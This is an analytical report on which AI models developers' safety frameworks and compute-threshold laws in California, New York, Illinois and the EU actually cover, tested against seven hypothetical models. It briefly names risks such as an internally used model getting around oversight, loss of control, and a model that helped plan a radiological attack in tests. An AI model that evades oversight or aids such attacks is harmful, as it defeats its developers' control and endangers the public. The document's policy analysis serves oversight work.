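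SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September and included a short safety section in the launch announcement. According to that section, the model let through 3.3 percent of risky requests in an internal hacking test and ranked first on an outside company's biosafety benchmark with 62.4 percent. The announcement gives no score for virology or for knowledge of chemical weapons. Grok 4.6's results are a poor substitute for the missing scores because Grok 4.7 has a new base model and what SpaceXAI calls "an entirely new safeguard stack". Under either reading of the June text, SpaceXAI had to evaluate Grok 4.7 before releasing it to the public. It may have run the full set of tests, but the framework does not require it to publish the results.

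## Laws that set coverage by training compute

Every developer discussed so far chose for itself which models to cover. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now limited that choice. Their laws determine coverage mainly by the number of operations used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 in the three states and 10^25 in the EU.

### One definition in three states

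California's SB 53 came first, taking effect in January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, so coverage begins well before release.

The main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework for their frontier models, and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. A smaller company that exceeds the compute threshold has lighter duties. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but its report on each new model need only cover basics such as intended uses and supported languages.

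A large developer therefore couldn't satisfy the law with Nvidia's definition, under which a model must outperform every other model. But the law largely leaves the content of the framework to the company. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can choose a lenient capability threshold, as long as it applies that threshold to every model above the law's compute threshold.

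The law doesn't count harm from information as a catastrophic risk if people can already get the information in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can't use this exclusion just because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers, even if its own model therefore adds little marginal risk.

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and uses another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. Someone who downloads that model and fine-tunes it with little compute isn't a frontier developer, because the definition requires them to have themselves used enough computing power to reach the threshold.

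A large developer must publish new risk summaries when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. The law doesn't define the phrase, so developers still decide which modifications count, but they must describe in their frameworks how they decide.

**Internal use.** The framework must explain how the developer manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of these risks. The summaries are confidential, so the public learns little from them about unreleased models.

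New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) defines a frontier model the same way California does.

The original New York law would also have covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost over $5 million in compute, according to the National Law Review. The amendment removed this provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). None of the three states now has a rule for distillation, so a small distilled model can apparently fall outside the law even if it keeps much of a covered model's ability.

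New York's remaining differences are limits on what its law covers. According to New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the law applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a large developer's failure to follow its own framework.

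Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Senate's text, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute test and treats fine-tuning the same way. It delays the framework duty until 2028 but then adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor gets access to any material reasonably necessary for the audit, which should include the records needed to check whether a company has left out a model.

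### The European presumption

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is close to the definition developers accepted at Seoul. To make its definition workable, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can then contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less advanced than the leading models. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

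In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the training compute threshold can argue that the model trails its rivals, but it has to persuade a regulator. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the company's own staff could make that judgment and skip the deeper assessment. EU law has no revenue test, though smaller companies get some simplified procedures.

The EU's rules for modified models depend on who makes the change. If another company fine-tunes a model with more than a third of the compute used to train the original, it becomes the provider of a new model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also gives a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for systemic-risk models. Microsoft's framework uses the same figures. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes count as part of the same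 model's lifecycle. The EU treats distillation more strictly than the American states do. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines also count the compute used to train the original model toward a distilled model's total.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, can require a risk assessment of an update even if the developer calls it "the same model". The Code's chapter on these risks, as set out in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to update their report on a model if its capabilities change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment before offering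 the changed version to customers. OpenAI's argument that a Pro model is only a setting would be weaker under the Code, which lists extra computing power among its examples of what can change a model's capabilities.

Internal use is partly covered. Signatories agree to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and to run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout its life. But the full assessment is generally due before the model goes on the market. The Commission counts some internal use as a market release, such as use in a process essential to providing a service to others. It is unclear whether that includes employees using a model to write a product's code.

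These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

### Models similar to one already assessed

The Code lightens the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model the developer picks. The reference model has normally been through the full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, but it can also be one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

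The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability. Small gains that don't materially increase the risk are allowed.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

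The table shows what changes for a model that qualifies.

| Duty | Other covered models | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test it | Required, unless the developer can't find qualified ones | Not required |
| Give outside researchers free access after release | Required | Not required |
| Update the report every six months | Required for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Not required if it qualifies for every identified risk |
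| Publish a summary of the report | Required where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The developer still has to identify the model's risks, run the quick tests and justify the comparison to the AI Office. This is a better use of a baseline than in most of the voluntary clauses, because the comparison covers dangerous abilities as well as general ones, and the developer makes it after some testing instead of using it to skip testing.

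The Code also seems to prevent developers from avoiding full assessment through a series of small upgrades. Suppose a developer fully assesses model A, then treats the slightly stronger model B as similarly safe. B can't serve as the reference for model C, because a reference model must have completed the full process and the Code treats B as having skipped parts of it. C would therefore have to be compared with A. If B could be the reference for C, and C for D, the models could become much more dangerous without another full assessment. The Code is weaker on older models, because some qualify as reference models even if nobody has tested them to its standard.

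Under the Code's one outright exemption based on the market, a developer doesn't have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is sensible because a thief has little reason to steal weights when better ones are free.

### Estimating the compute

When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, outsiders can estimate the compute with a simple formula:

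C = 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. For each token, a parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust it takes roughly four more operations. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

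Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 6 × 55 billion = 3.3 × 10^11 operations. The model would pass the European line at about 30 trillion tokens and the American line at about 303 trillion. Nvidia pretrained it on about 20 trillion:

6 × (5.5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6.6 × 10^24

That is two-thirds of the European threshold and about a fifteenth of the American one. Mistakenly using all 550 billion parameters would give a figure ten times as large and put Ultra well above the European threshold.

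The formula estimates only pretraining compute, but the laws also count later training. Ultra would reach 10^25 operations if Nvidia used another 3.4 × 10^24, about half the pretraining total, on reinforcement learning and other later stages. That is possible for a model built to run agents. The EU might also count some of the compute used for the models that helped train Ultra. To reach 10^26, Nvidia would have had to use about fourteen times as much compute on later training as on pretraining, which is very unlikely.

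### Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere and xAI

The same estimate gives a rough idea of which laws apply to the companies with the narrowest or vaguest promises.

| Company | Over $500 million in revenue? | Recent large model | Above 10^26 (three states)? | Above 10^25 (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Ergo, 55 billion active parameters | Very unlikely | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Yes | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 55 billion active | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
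| Cohere | Unclear | Command A+, 25 billion active | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| xAI | Yes, with its parent SpaceX | Grok 4.7, size apparently unpublished | Very likely | Very likely |

xAI is the clearest case, even without figures for its models. It has stated that its framework complies with California's law, which would be an odd thing to claim if it had no frontier models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists Grok 3 among the models in the EU's systemic-risk category, and xAI has since trained larger ones.

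Amazon's Ergo has the same number of active parameters as Ultra, so it too would cross the European threshold at about 30 trillion tokens of pretraining. That is within the range of recent large training runs, but Ergo's token count does not appear to be public. Amazon may also be training larger models. If one of them is on course to exceed 10^26 operations, Amazon is already a large frontier developer under California law, and outsiders might not know.

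Cohere's Command A+ would have to be trained on about 67 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations, and on 667 trillion to reach 10^26. Cohere could have used a lot of compute on later training, but probably not enough to reach 10^26. Its revenue is therefore unlikely to matter, because the state laws place no obligations on a company without a frontier model.

The laws add the least coverage for Nvidia and Cohere, whose own frameworks exclude the most models. Those voluntary frameworks are probably the only published promises about catastrophic risk that apply to the two companies' main models.

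### Two documents at one company

California requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. This gives companies a reason to put their legal duties in one document and their more ambitious promises in another.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, serves as its official framework in California and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. It covers frontier models as California defines them and systemic-risk models as the EU defines them. The company's Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and, OpenAI says, doesn't depend on the laws' compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework can therefore cover a model trained with little compute if OpenAI judges that the model has a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds.

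The legal document is narrower in other ways. Its risk process applies to models that OpenAI "has deployed externally", and to internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around oversight. California's law mentions that risk as one example of the dangers of internal use, so OpenAI seems to have committed to addressing somewhat less than the full category. The legal document also doesn't explicitly require OpenAI to halt development. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model with unacceptable risks until it has reduced them, while the promise to stop developing a model at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework.

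A breach of the Preparedness Framework may therefore not break California's law. A breach could break it if OpenAI had made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which the law forbids in any document. But the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, which might include a promise that OpenAI meant to keep when publishing it.

Anthropic also has two frameworks. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. The voluntary policy covers more models, because its Risk Reports include public models below California's training-compute threshold.

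Separating the documents has an advantage, because a cautious lawyer would advise making fewer promises if every one became legally binding. Neither company is hiding anything by doing this, but readers have to work out which promises a regulator can enforce.

xAI uses a single framework for both purposes. This gives its wording more legal force than it might appear to have. xAI never defined "frontier AI models", but a framework that meets California's law has to apply to at least every xAI model above 10^26 operations. If such a model is released without the evaluation that xAI calls a precondition, the company may have violated the law as well as its own policy. California also requires risk summaries no later than the day of release. Grok 4.5's safety card came six days late by that standard, if the model is above the line and xAI had not already published the summaries elsewhere.

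### How good a test compute is

A compute threshold has advantages over the clauses in companies' own frameworks. A developer knows early whether the law will apply, and that doesn't change when a rival releases a better model. Staff also don't need to decide whether an improvement is "significant". If OpenAI's promise to publish a safety report had depended on compute, the dispute over GPT-4.1 would have been about whether its training compute exceeded the threshold.

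Outsiders often can't check that number, however. The formula works for Ultra because Nvidia published the figures. Developers of the leading closed models usually don't publish them, so the public has to trust the developers, though a regulator or an Illinois auditor could ask for the records.

The more serious problem is that a capable model can be trained with relatively little compute. Ultra, a leading American open-weight model, is far below the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, which helped people plan a radiological attack in tests, was probably trained with much less compute than that too. As training methods improve, the states' threshold and the compute condition in Meta's framework will both exclude more such models.

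California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. For now, they chose not to burden those companies.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as developers spend more on training. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter had assumed that the duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest it, or adding tests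 of capability.

Raising the threshold would reduce the paperwork but exempt more of the capable models that need little compute to train. Capability tests address both problems, but they bring back some of the judgment that a compute threshold avoids. The Code's quick benchmarks are a reasonable compromise, because they sort models that are already covered and a regulator sees the results. A similar check below the threshold would be more useful. It could be a short set of biology and hacking tests for any general-purpose model whose weights a developer plans to publish, since nobody can reverse such a release.

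By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definition. It has to consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on the first two. These considerations don't include how many dangerous models a definition would miss, though the department must also review recent evidence and keep the definition in line with the technology.

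## Seven test models under each clause

The compute laws leave out many capable models, and for those a developer's own applicability clause is usually all that makes a safety assessment compulsory. The nine clauses are easiest to compare when each has to deal with the same models. Suppose a developer has these seven:

- Model A is a flagship that beats every existing model.
- Model B is a flagship that beats the developer's last one but trails its rivals.
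- Model C is a small model, distilled from the flagship, that scores nearly as well in biology.
- Model D is the developer's strongest model, which it has used only internally for a year.
- Model E is an update of a released model and is much better at cyberattack tasks.
- Model F is a fine-tuned version of another company's open-weight model.
- Model G is another company's model, which the developer sells through its cloud.

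Only A leads the industry. The developer assessed the original version of E and found it well below the developer's hacking threshold, but the update might reach it. Fine-tuning F took a small fraction of the compute used for the original. At xAI, the flagships and model D are all Groks.

In the table, "covered" means the developer has to assess the model, on a fair reading of its current framework. "Text does not say" means the answer depends on a word the developer hasn't defined or a judgment it has kept for itself. Nvidia's row is about the stress tests for extreme risks, which it clearly promises only for frontier models. Cohere's row is about its tests for harms such as bias and insecure code, because it promises no others.

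| Developer | A: best in the world | B: own best, behind rivals | C: small, distilled | D: internal only | E: update, better at hacking | F: fine-tuned from another firm's model | G: another firm's model, resold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Covered | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say | Covered | Text does not say | Text does not say |
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Covered | Text does not say | Covered | Text does not say | Not covered |
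| Google DeepMind | Covered | Covered | Text does not say | Text does not say | Covered | Text does not say | Not covered |
| Meta | Covered | Covered | Covered | Text does not say | Covered | Text does not say | Not covered |
| Microsoft | Covered | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Nvidia | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
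| Amazon | Covered | Text does not say | Text does not say | Text does not say | Covered | Text does not say | Not covered |
| Cohere | Covered | Covered | Covered | Text does not say | Covered | Text does not say | Not covered |
| xAI | Covered | Covered | Text does not say | Covered | Text does not say | Text does not say | Not covered |

Some of these answers are close calls, and a company's lawyers could argue for different ones. The wording doesn't settle the answer in 24 of the 63 cells, and 14 of those 24 are in the columns for D and F.

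All nine developers cover model A, and eight exclude model G. OpenAI is the exception only because its general test refers to any new deployment, without specifying who built the model. Only Microsoft sets a numerical threshold for when fine-tuning someone else's model makes the company responsible for it, and model F falls below that threshold.

Anthropic's and Cohere's frameworks cover Model C because they don't exclude small models. Meta's probably covers it too, because C probably meets the minimum set by the first Muse Spark. Other developers' frameworks could exclude C because its general ability is modest, even though its biology score is the reason to worry about it.

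### The flagship that trails its rivals

Most flagships from Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere look like model B, and so do some of xAI's. Five developers' frameworks cover B. Anthropic and Cohere include it regardless of how good it is. Google DeepMind and Meta include it based on how it compares with their own models, and xAI includes its main Grok models whatever their rank.

It is unclear whether the OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft frameworks cover B, but the practical risk differs among the companies. OpenAI would almost certainly test a new flagship, and the question rarely arises while its models are at or near the frontier. If OpenAI fell behind, it could say about B what a spokesperson said about GPT-4.1. Amazon has already tested Nova Premier, a model much like B.

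Microsoft is the most likely of the three to stop testing B early. If it still uses its old definition of "frontier capabilities", it would probably run general benchmarks at most, and no direct tests for weapons or hacking.

Nvidia's definition plainly excludes B, so its internal review committee could approve the model without seeing any results on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### A year inside the company

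Model D gives the frameworks the most trouble. Seven of them leave its coverage unclear, for reasons that fall into two groups.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have rules that could apply to D, but each depends on a judgment about how capable or dangerous the model is. Anthropic's rule is the strictest, because Anthropic would normally publish at least two Risk Reports during D's year and would have to decide each time whether D was dangerous enough to include.

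When an internal model comes into scope between two reports, Anthropic also promises to explain in the next one how it decided to deploy the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable. This gives staff a reason to write down on the first day why they think D is safe. But the promise applies only to models that Anthropic has judged risky enough to include, and a model like D might never be one.

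The main duties at Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Cohere are tied to deployment or launch, which makes them difficult to apply to D. Google DeepMind has rules for risky internal use but no deadline for finding out whether they apply to D. Meta's definition covers models it is developing "for deployment", and its framework elsewhere treats internal use as a kind of deployment. This favors covering D, though Meta doesn't say so explicitly. Amazon promises tests during training, but only for "frontier models". Cohere's main rule takes effect as a launch approaches, and D is never launched.

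xAI is the only developer that clearly covers D. It must find a model's risks acceptable before using it, and it has to assess its frontier models fully at least once a year. The yearly assessment could come as late as D's twelfth month, though.

D's most obvious danger is that it could speed up AI research faster than its developer can supervise. In METR's December 2025 comparison, five of the nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon) listed automated AI research among the risks they cover, but all five leave it unclear whether they cover D. xAI would have to assess D, but perhaps not for its ability to speed up AI research. At the time of the comparison, xAI listed only malicious use and loss of control, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said xAI's tests had "gaping holes" because they included no data on AI research.

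### The update that is better at hacking

Seven frameworks cover model E, but the case would be harder in practice than it is in this example. The example assumes the developer already knows that the update is much better at cyberattacks, which nobody would normally know until somebody tested it.

At OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon, staff may have to decide whether E needs a full evaluation before they run any hacking tests. If they wrongly decide that it doesn't, E will be released untested and the company will still have followed its framework. Microsoft is in a better position because the general benchmarks it repeats after later training include software engineering, a skill that tends to improve along with hacking.

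OpenAI's list of examples includes updates with "unexpectedly" significant increases in capability. That example would not cover E if OpenAI had trained it to be good at hacking, perhaps to help companies find their own security flaws, because OpenAI would have expected the increase. OpenAI's general test would still cover E, because the update has a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold.

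Anthropic has to include E in its next Risk Report because E is public, but it doesn't have to analyze E's hacking ability. A Risk Report must cover at least the policy's four capability thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None of these concerns cyberattacks, so a jump in hacking ability alone wouldn't cross any threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy did list cyber operations, according to METR's comparison. The company still tests its models for hacking and publishes results in its system cards, so E would probably get such tests, though they would be voluntary.

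Cohere's framework also covers E but requires little of the company, because its no-regression rule does not cover gains in ability. Under xAI's framework, whether E needs a new evaluation depends on how one reconciles "may" in one passage with "precondition" in another.

### Bars, events and risks

All nine companies let their own staff interpret at least one important term. At Amazon, OpenAI and xAI, that term is "frontier". Anthropic's staff decide what counts as "significantly" more dangerous, and Google DeepMind's decide how "near" a small model is to the company's best. Nvidia's definition produces the firmest answers in the table, but only because it excludes nearly everything. Nvidia's staff still have to decide whether a model's capabilities are "distinct" or "undefined" when they score it.

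The companies narrow their promises at different points. Nvidia sets a high bar for calling a model "frontier", which excludes six of the seven test models. Microsoft may do the same at its second stage, and Amazon could if it chose a strict definition. A high bar mostly affects trailing flagships and small models.

Other companies narrow their promises by limiting when an assessment is required. Google DeepMind's main assessment comes before external release, Cohere's comes before launch, and xAI may be able to skip new tests for an update. These limits can exclude even the most capable model in the world until it is released.

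Limits on which risks a framework covers are harder to see because they don't change any cell in the table. For example, Cohere has no threshold for biological weapons, and Anthropic has none for hacking. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named dangers. To qualify, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. A slow harm that people could in principle reverse would not qualify, even if it were very large.

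A commitment applies only to cases that fall within all of these limits. Suppose model B could help a novice make a pathogen. Nvidia lists biological weapons as a hazard of frontier models but doesn't count B as one. Cohere's framework covers B but doesn't list biological weapons. Neither company has to run a biological test on B, even though Nvidia's framework looks strict about risks and Cohere's looks broad in the models it covers. To close the gap, Nvidia would need to change its definition of a frontier model, while Cohere could add a test without changing which models it covers.

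A single ranking of the nine clauses would mislead. Anthropic's framework has the broadest coverage of public models but one of the shorter lists of risks. Google DeepMind's framework has a longer list, including harmful manipulation, but sets no clear date for assessing a model that stays inside the company. Which framework protects people better depends on whether the next dangerous model is a public model that can hack or an internal model that does research.

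### What outside reviewers have noticed

Reviewers seem to have written much less about coverage than about thresholds and safeguards. In its December 2025 comparison, METR observed that some companies without frontier models promise intensive testing only once their models approach frontier performance, citing passages from Magic, G42 and Microsoft. Model B is in this situation, though METR was describing the practice, not criticizing it. METR also noted that Nvidia and Cohere emphasize risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophic risk alone.

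The Future of Life Institute came closest to discussing model D. In its July 2026 index, it advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". The institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the Hugging Face breach, which gave its advice more weight. The institute also credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework.

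The index doesn't grade Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia or Cohere, so it doesn't assess Nvidia's definition, the narrowest of the nine, or Amazon's lack of one. The institute did grade DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and it urged all four to publish a full safety framework. Model G is troubling when one of these four developed it, because a cloud company that hosts it can't rely on the developer's framework.

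*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) doesn't compare companies' coverage, but it explains why coverage comes first. Its contributors include staff from SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. In established safety standards, an organization sets the scope before it identifies or measures any risk, by defining the boundaries of the system, the models involved and the likely downstream uses. Ziosi and colleagues write that this planning stage determines which impacts get attention and how success will be measured. By that standard, a developer that decides whether a model is "frontier" only when the model is ready is taking the first step near the end of the process.

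### Published proposals for better wording

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that need to satisfy the EU Code of Practice and California's law. METR doesn't claim that the template would reduce risks to an acceptable level, and says it isn't what METR would recommend if those laws didn't exist. But it is clearer than most of the nine frameworks about which models it covers, because it ties tests to specific points in a model's lifecycle.

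Under the template, a developer starts assessing a frontier model when pretraining begins and continues throughout the model's life. It runs quick, possibly automated tests at points such as these:

- each time effective compute doubles
- after each phase of post-training, the further training that follows pretraining
- before new teams inside the company get access
- before the model gets new tools
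- before the model runs significant internal operations

A full assessment is due before release and whenever the model's abilities, or the ways people can use it, change materially.

If Model B counts as a frontier model, the developer tests it under these rules from early in training, regardless of how it ranks against rivals. But the template's timing rules use "frontier AI model" without defining it, so a developer could again dispute whether B counts. Since METR built the template around existing laws, the obvious solution is to borrow the compute tests in those laws, which would cover B if it were large enough. Google DeepMind's wording, which covers a model that comes near the company's own best, would help cover flagships too small to meet those tests.

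Model D would get far more testing than the nine frameworks clearly require. If its effective compute grew a hundredfold between the first check and the end of pretraining, the developer would run six more quick tests in that period, because a hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings. It would run others after post-training, before each new team began using D, and before giving D serious work. However, full assessments are scheduled only before release and every six months for the developer's most capable models on sale. Since D is never on sale, it would get a full assessment only if something about it changed materially, and it could go a year without one.

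The template's largest improvement on current practice is for model E. The developer must run a quick test after post-training, so nobody has to guess first whether the update is dangerous. If the test shows a large gain in hacking ability, the developer must do the full assessment. A modest drawback is that the developer will also run automated tests on many updates that turn out to be harmless.

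A developer could still weaken these rules when adopting them, because METR's template joins the trigger points with "and/or" and leaves a blank for the developer to justify the ones it chooses. A company that kept the compute doublings but deleted the points about internal use would remove most of the template's coverage of D.

G42, an Emirati company that signed the Seoul commitments, also compares its models with other companies' models, but it uses a safe model as the baseline instead of the best one. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that tests have shown to be definitely below a danger threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below that threshold too. This approach would suit developers behind the frontier.

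Suppose model B scores 40 on a test of hazardous biology. If a rival's model scored 55 and thorough testing had shown it to be safe, B probably doesn't need the expensive tests. If the only models ahead of B are dangerous or untested, scoring below them doesn't show that B is safe, and G42 has to evaluate B further unless its own preliminary tests rule out the danger. The rule exempts weak models from the expensive tests much as an industry baseline does, but it doesn't get looser when a rival releases something more dangerous. It depends on good benchmarks and on someone having tested the other model properly, ideally without its safeguards.

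Even with better wording, each developer would still interpret it for itself. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that third parties should probably determine which developers have to submit risk analyses and whether those analyses are good enough, while trying to spare smaller companies unnecessary work. Anthropic hasn't given any outsider the power to decide which of its own models its framework covers.

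OpenAI has the earliest chance to change its clause because it is already rewriting its framework. Constantin reports that outside organizations are due to take part in the rewrite. They could push for a definition of "frontier model" and for a test before any powerful model is used inside the company. Those two changes would settle most of what OpenAI now leaves open about models B and D.
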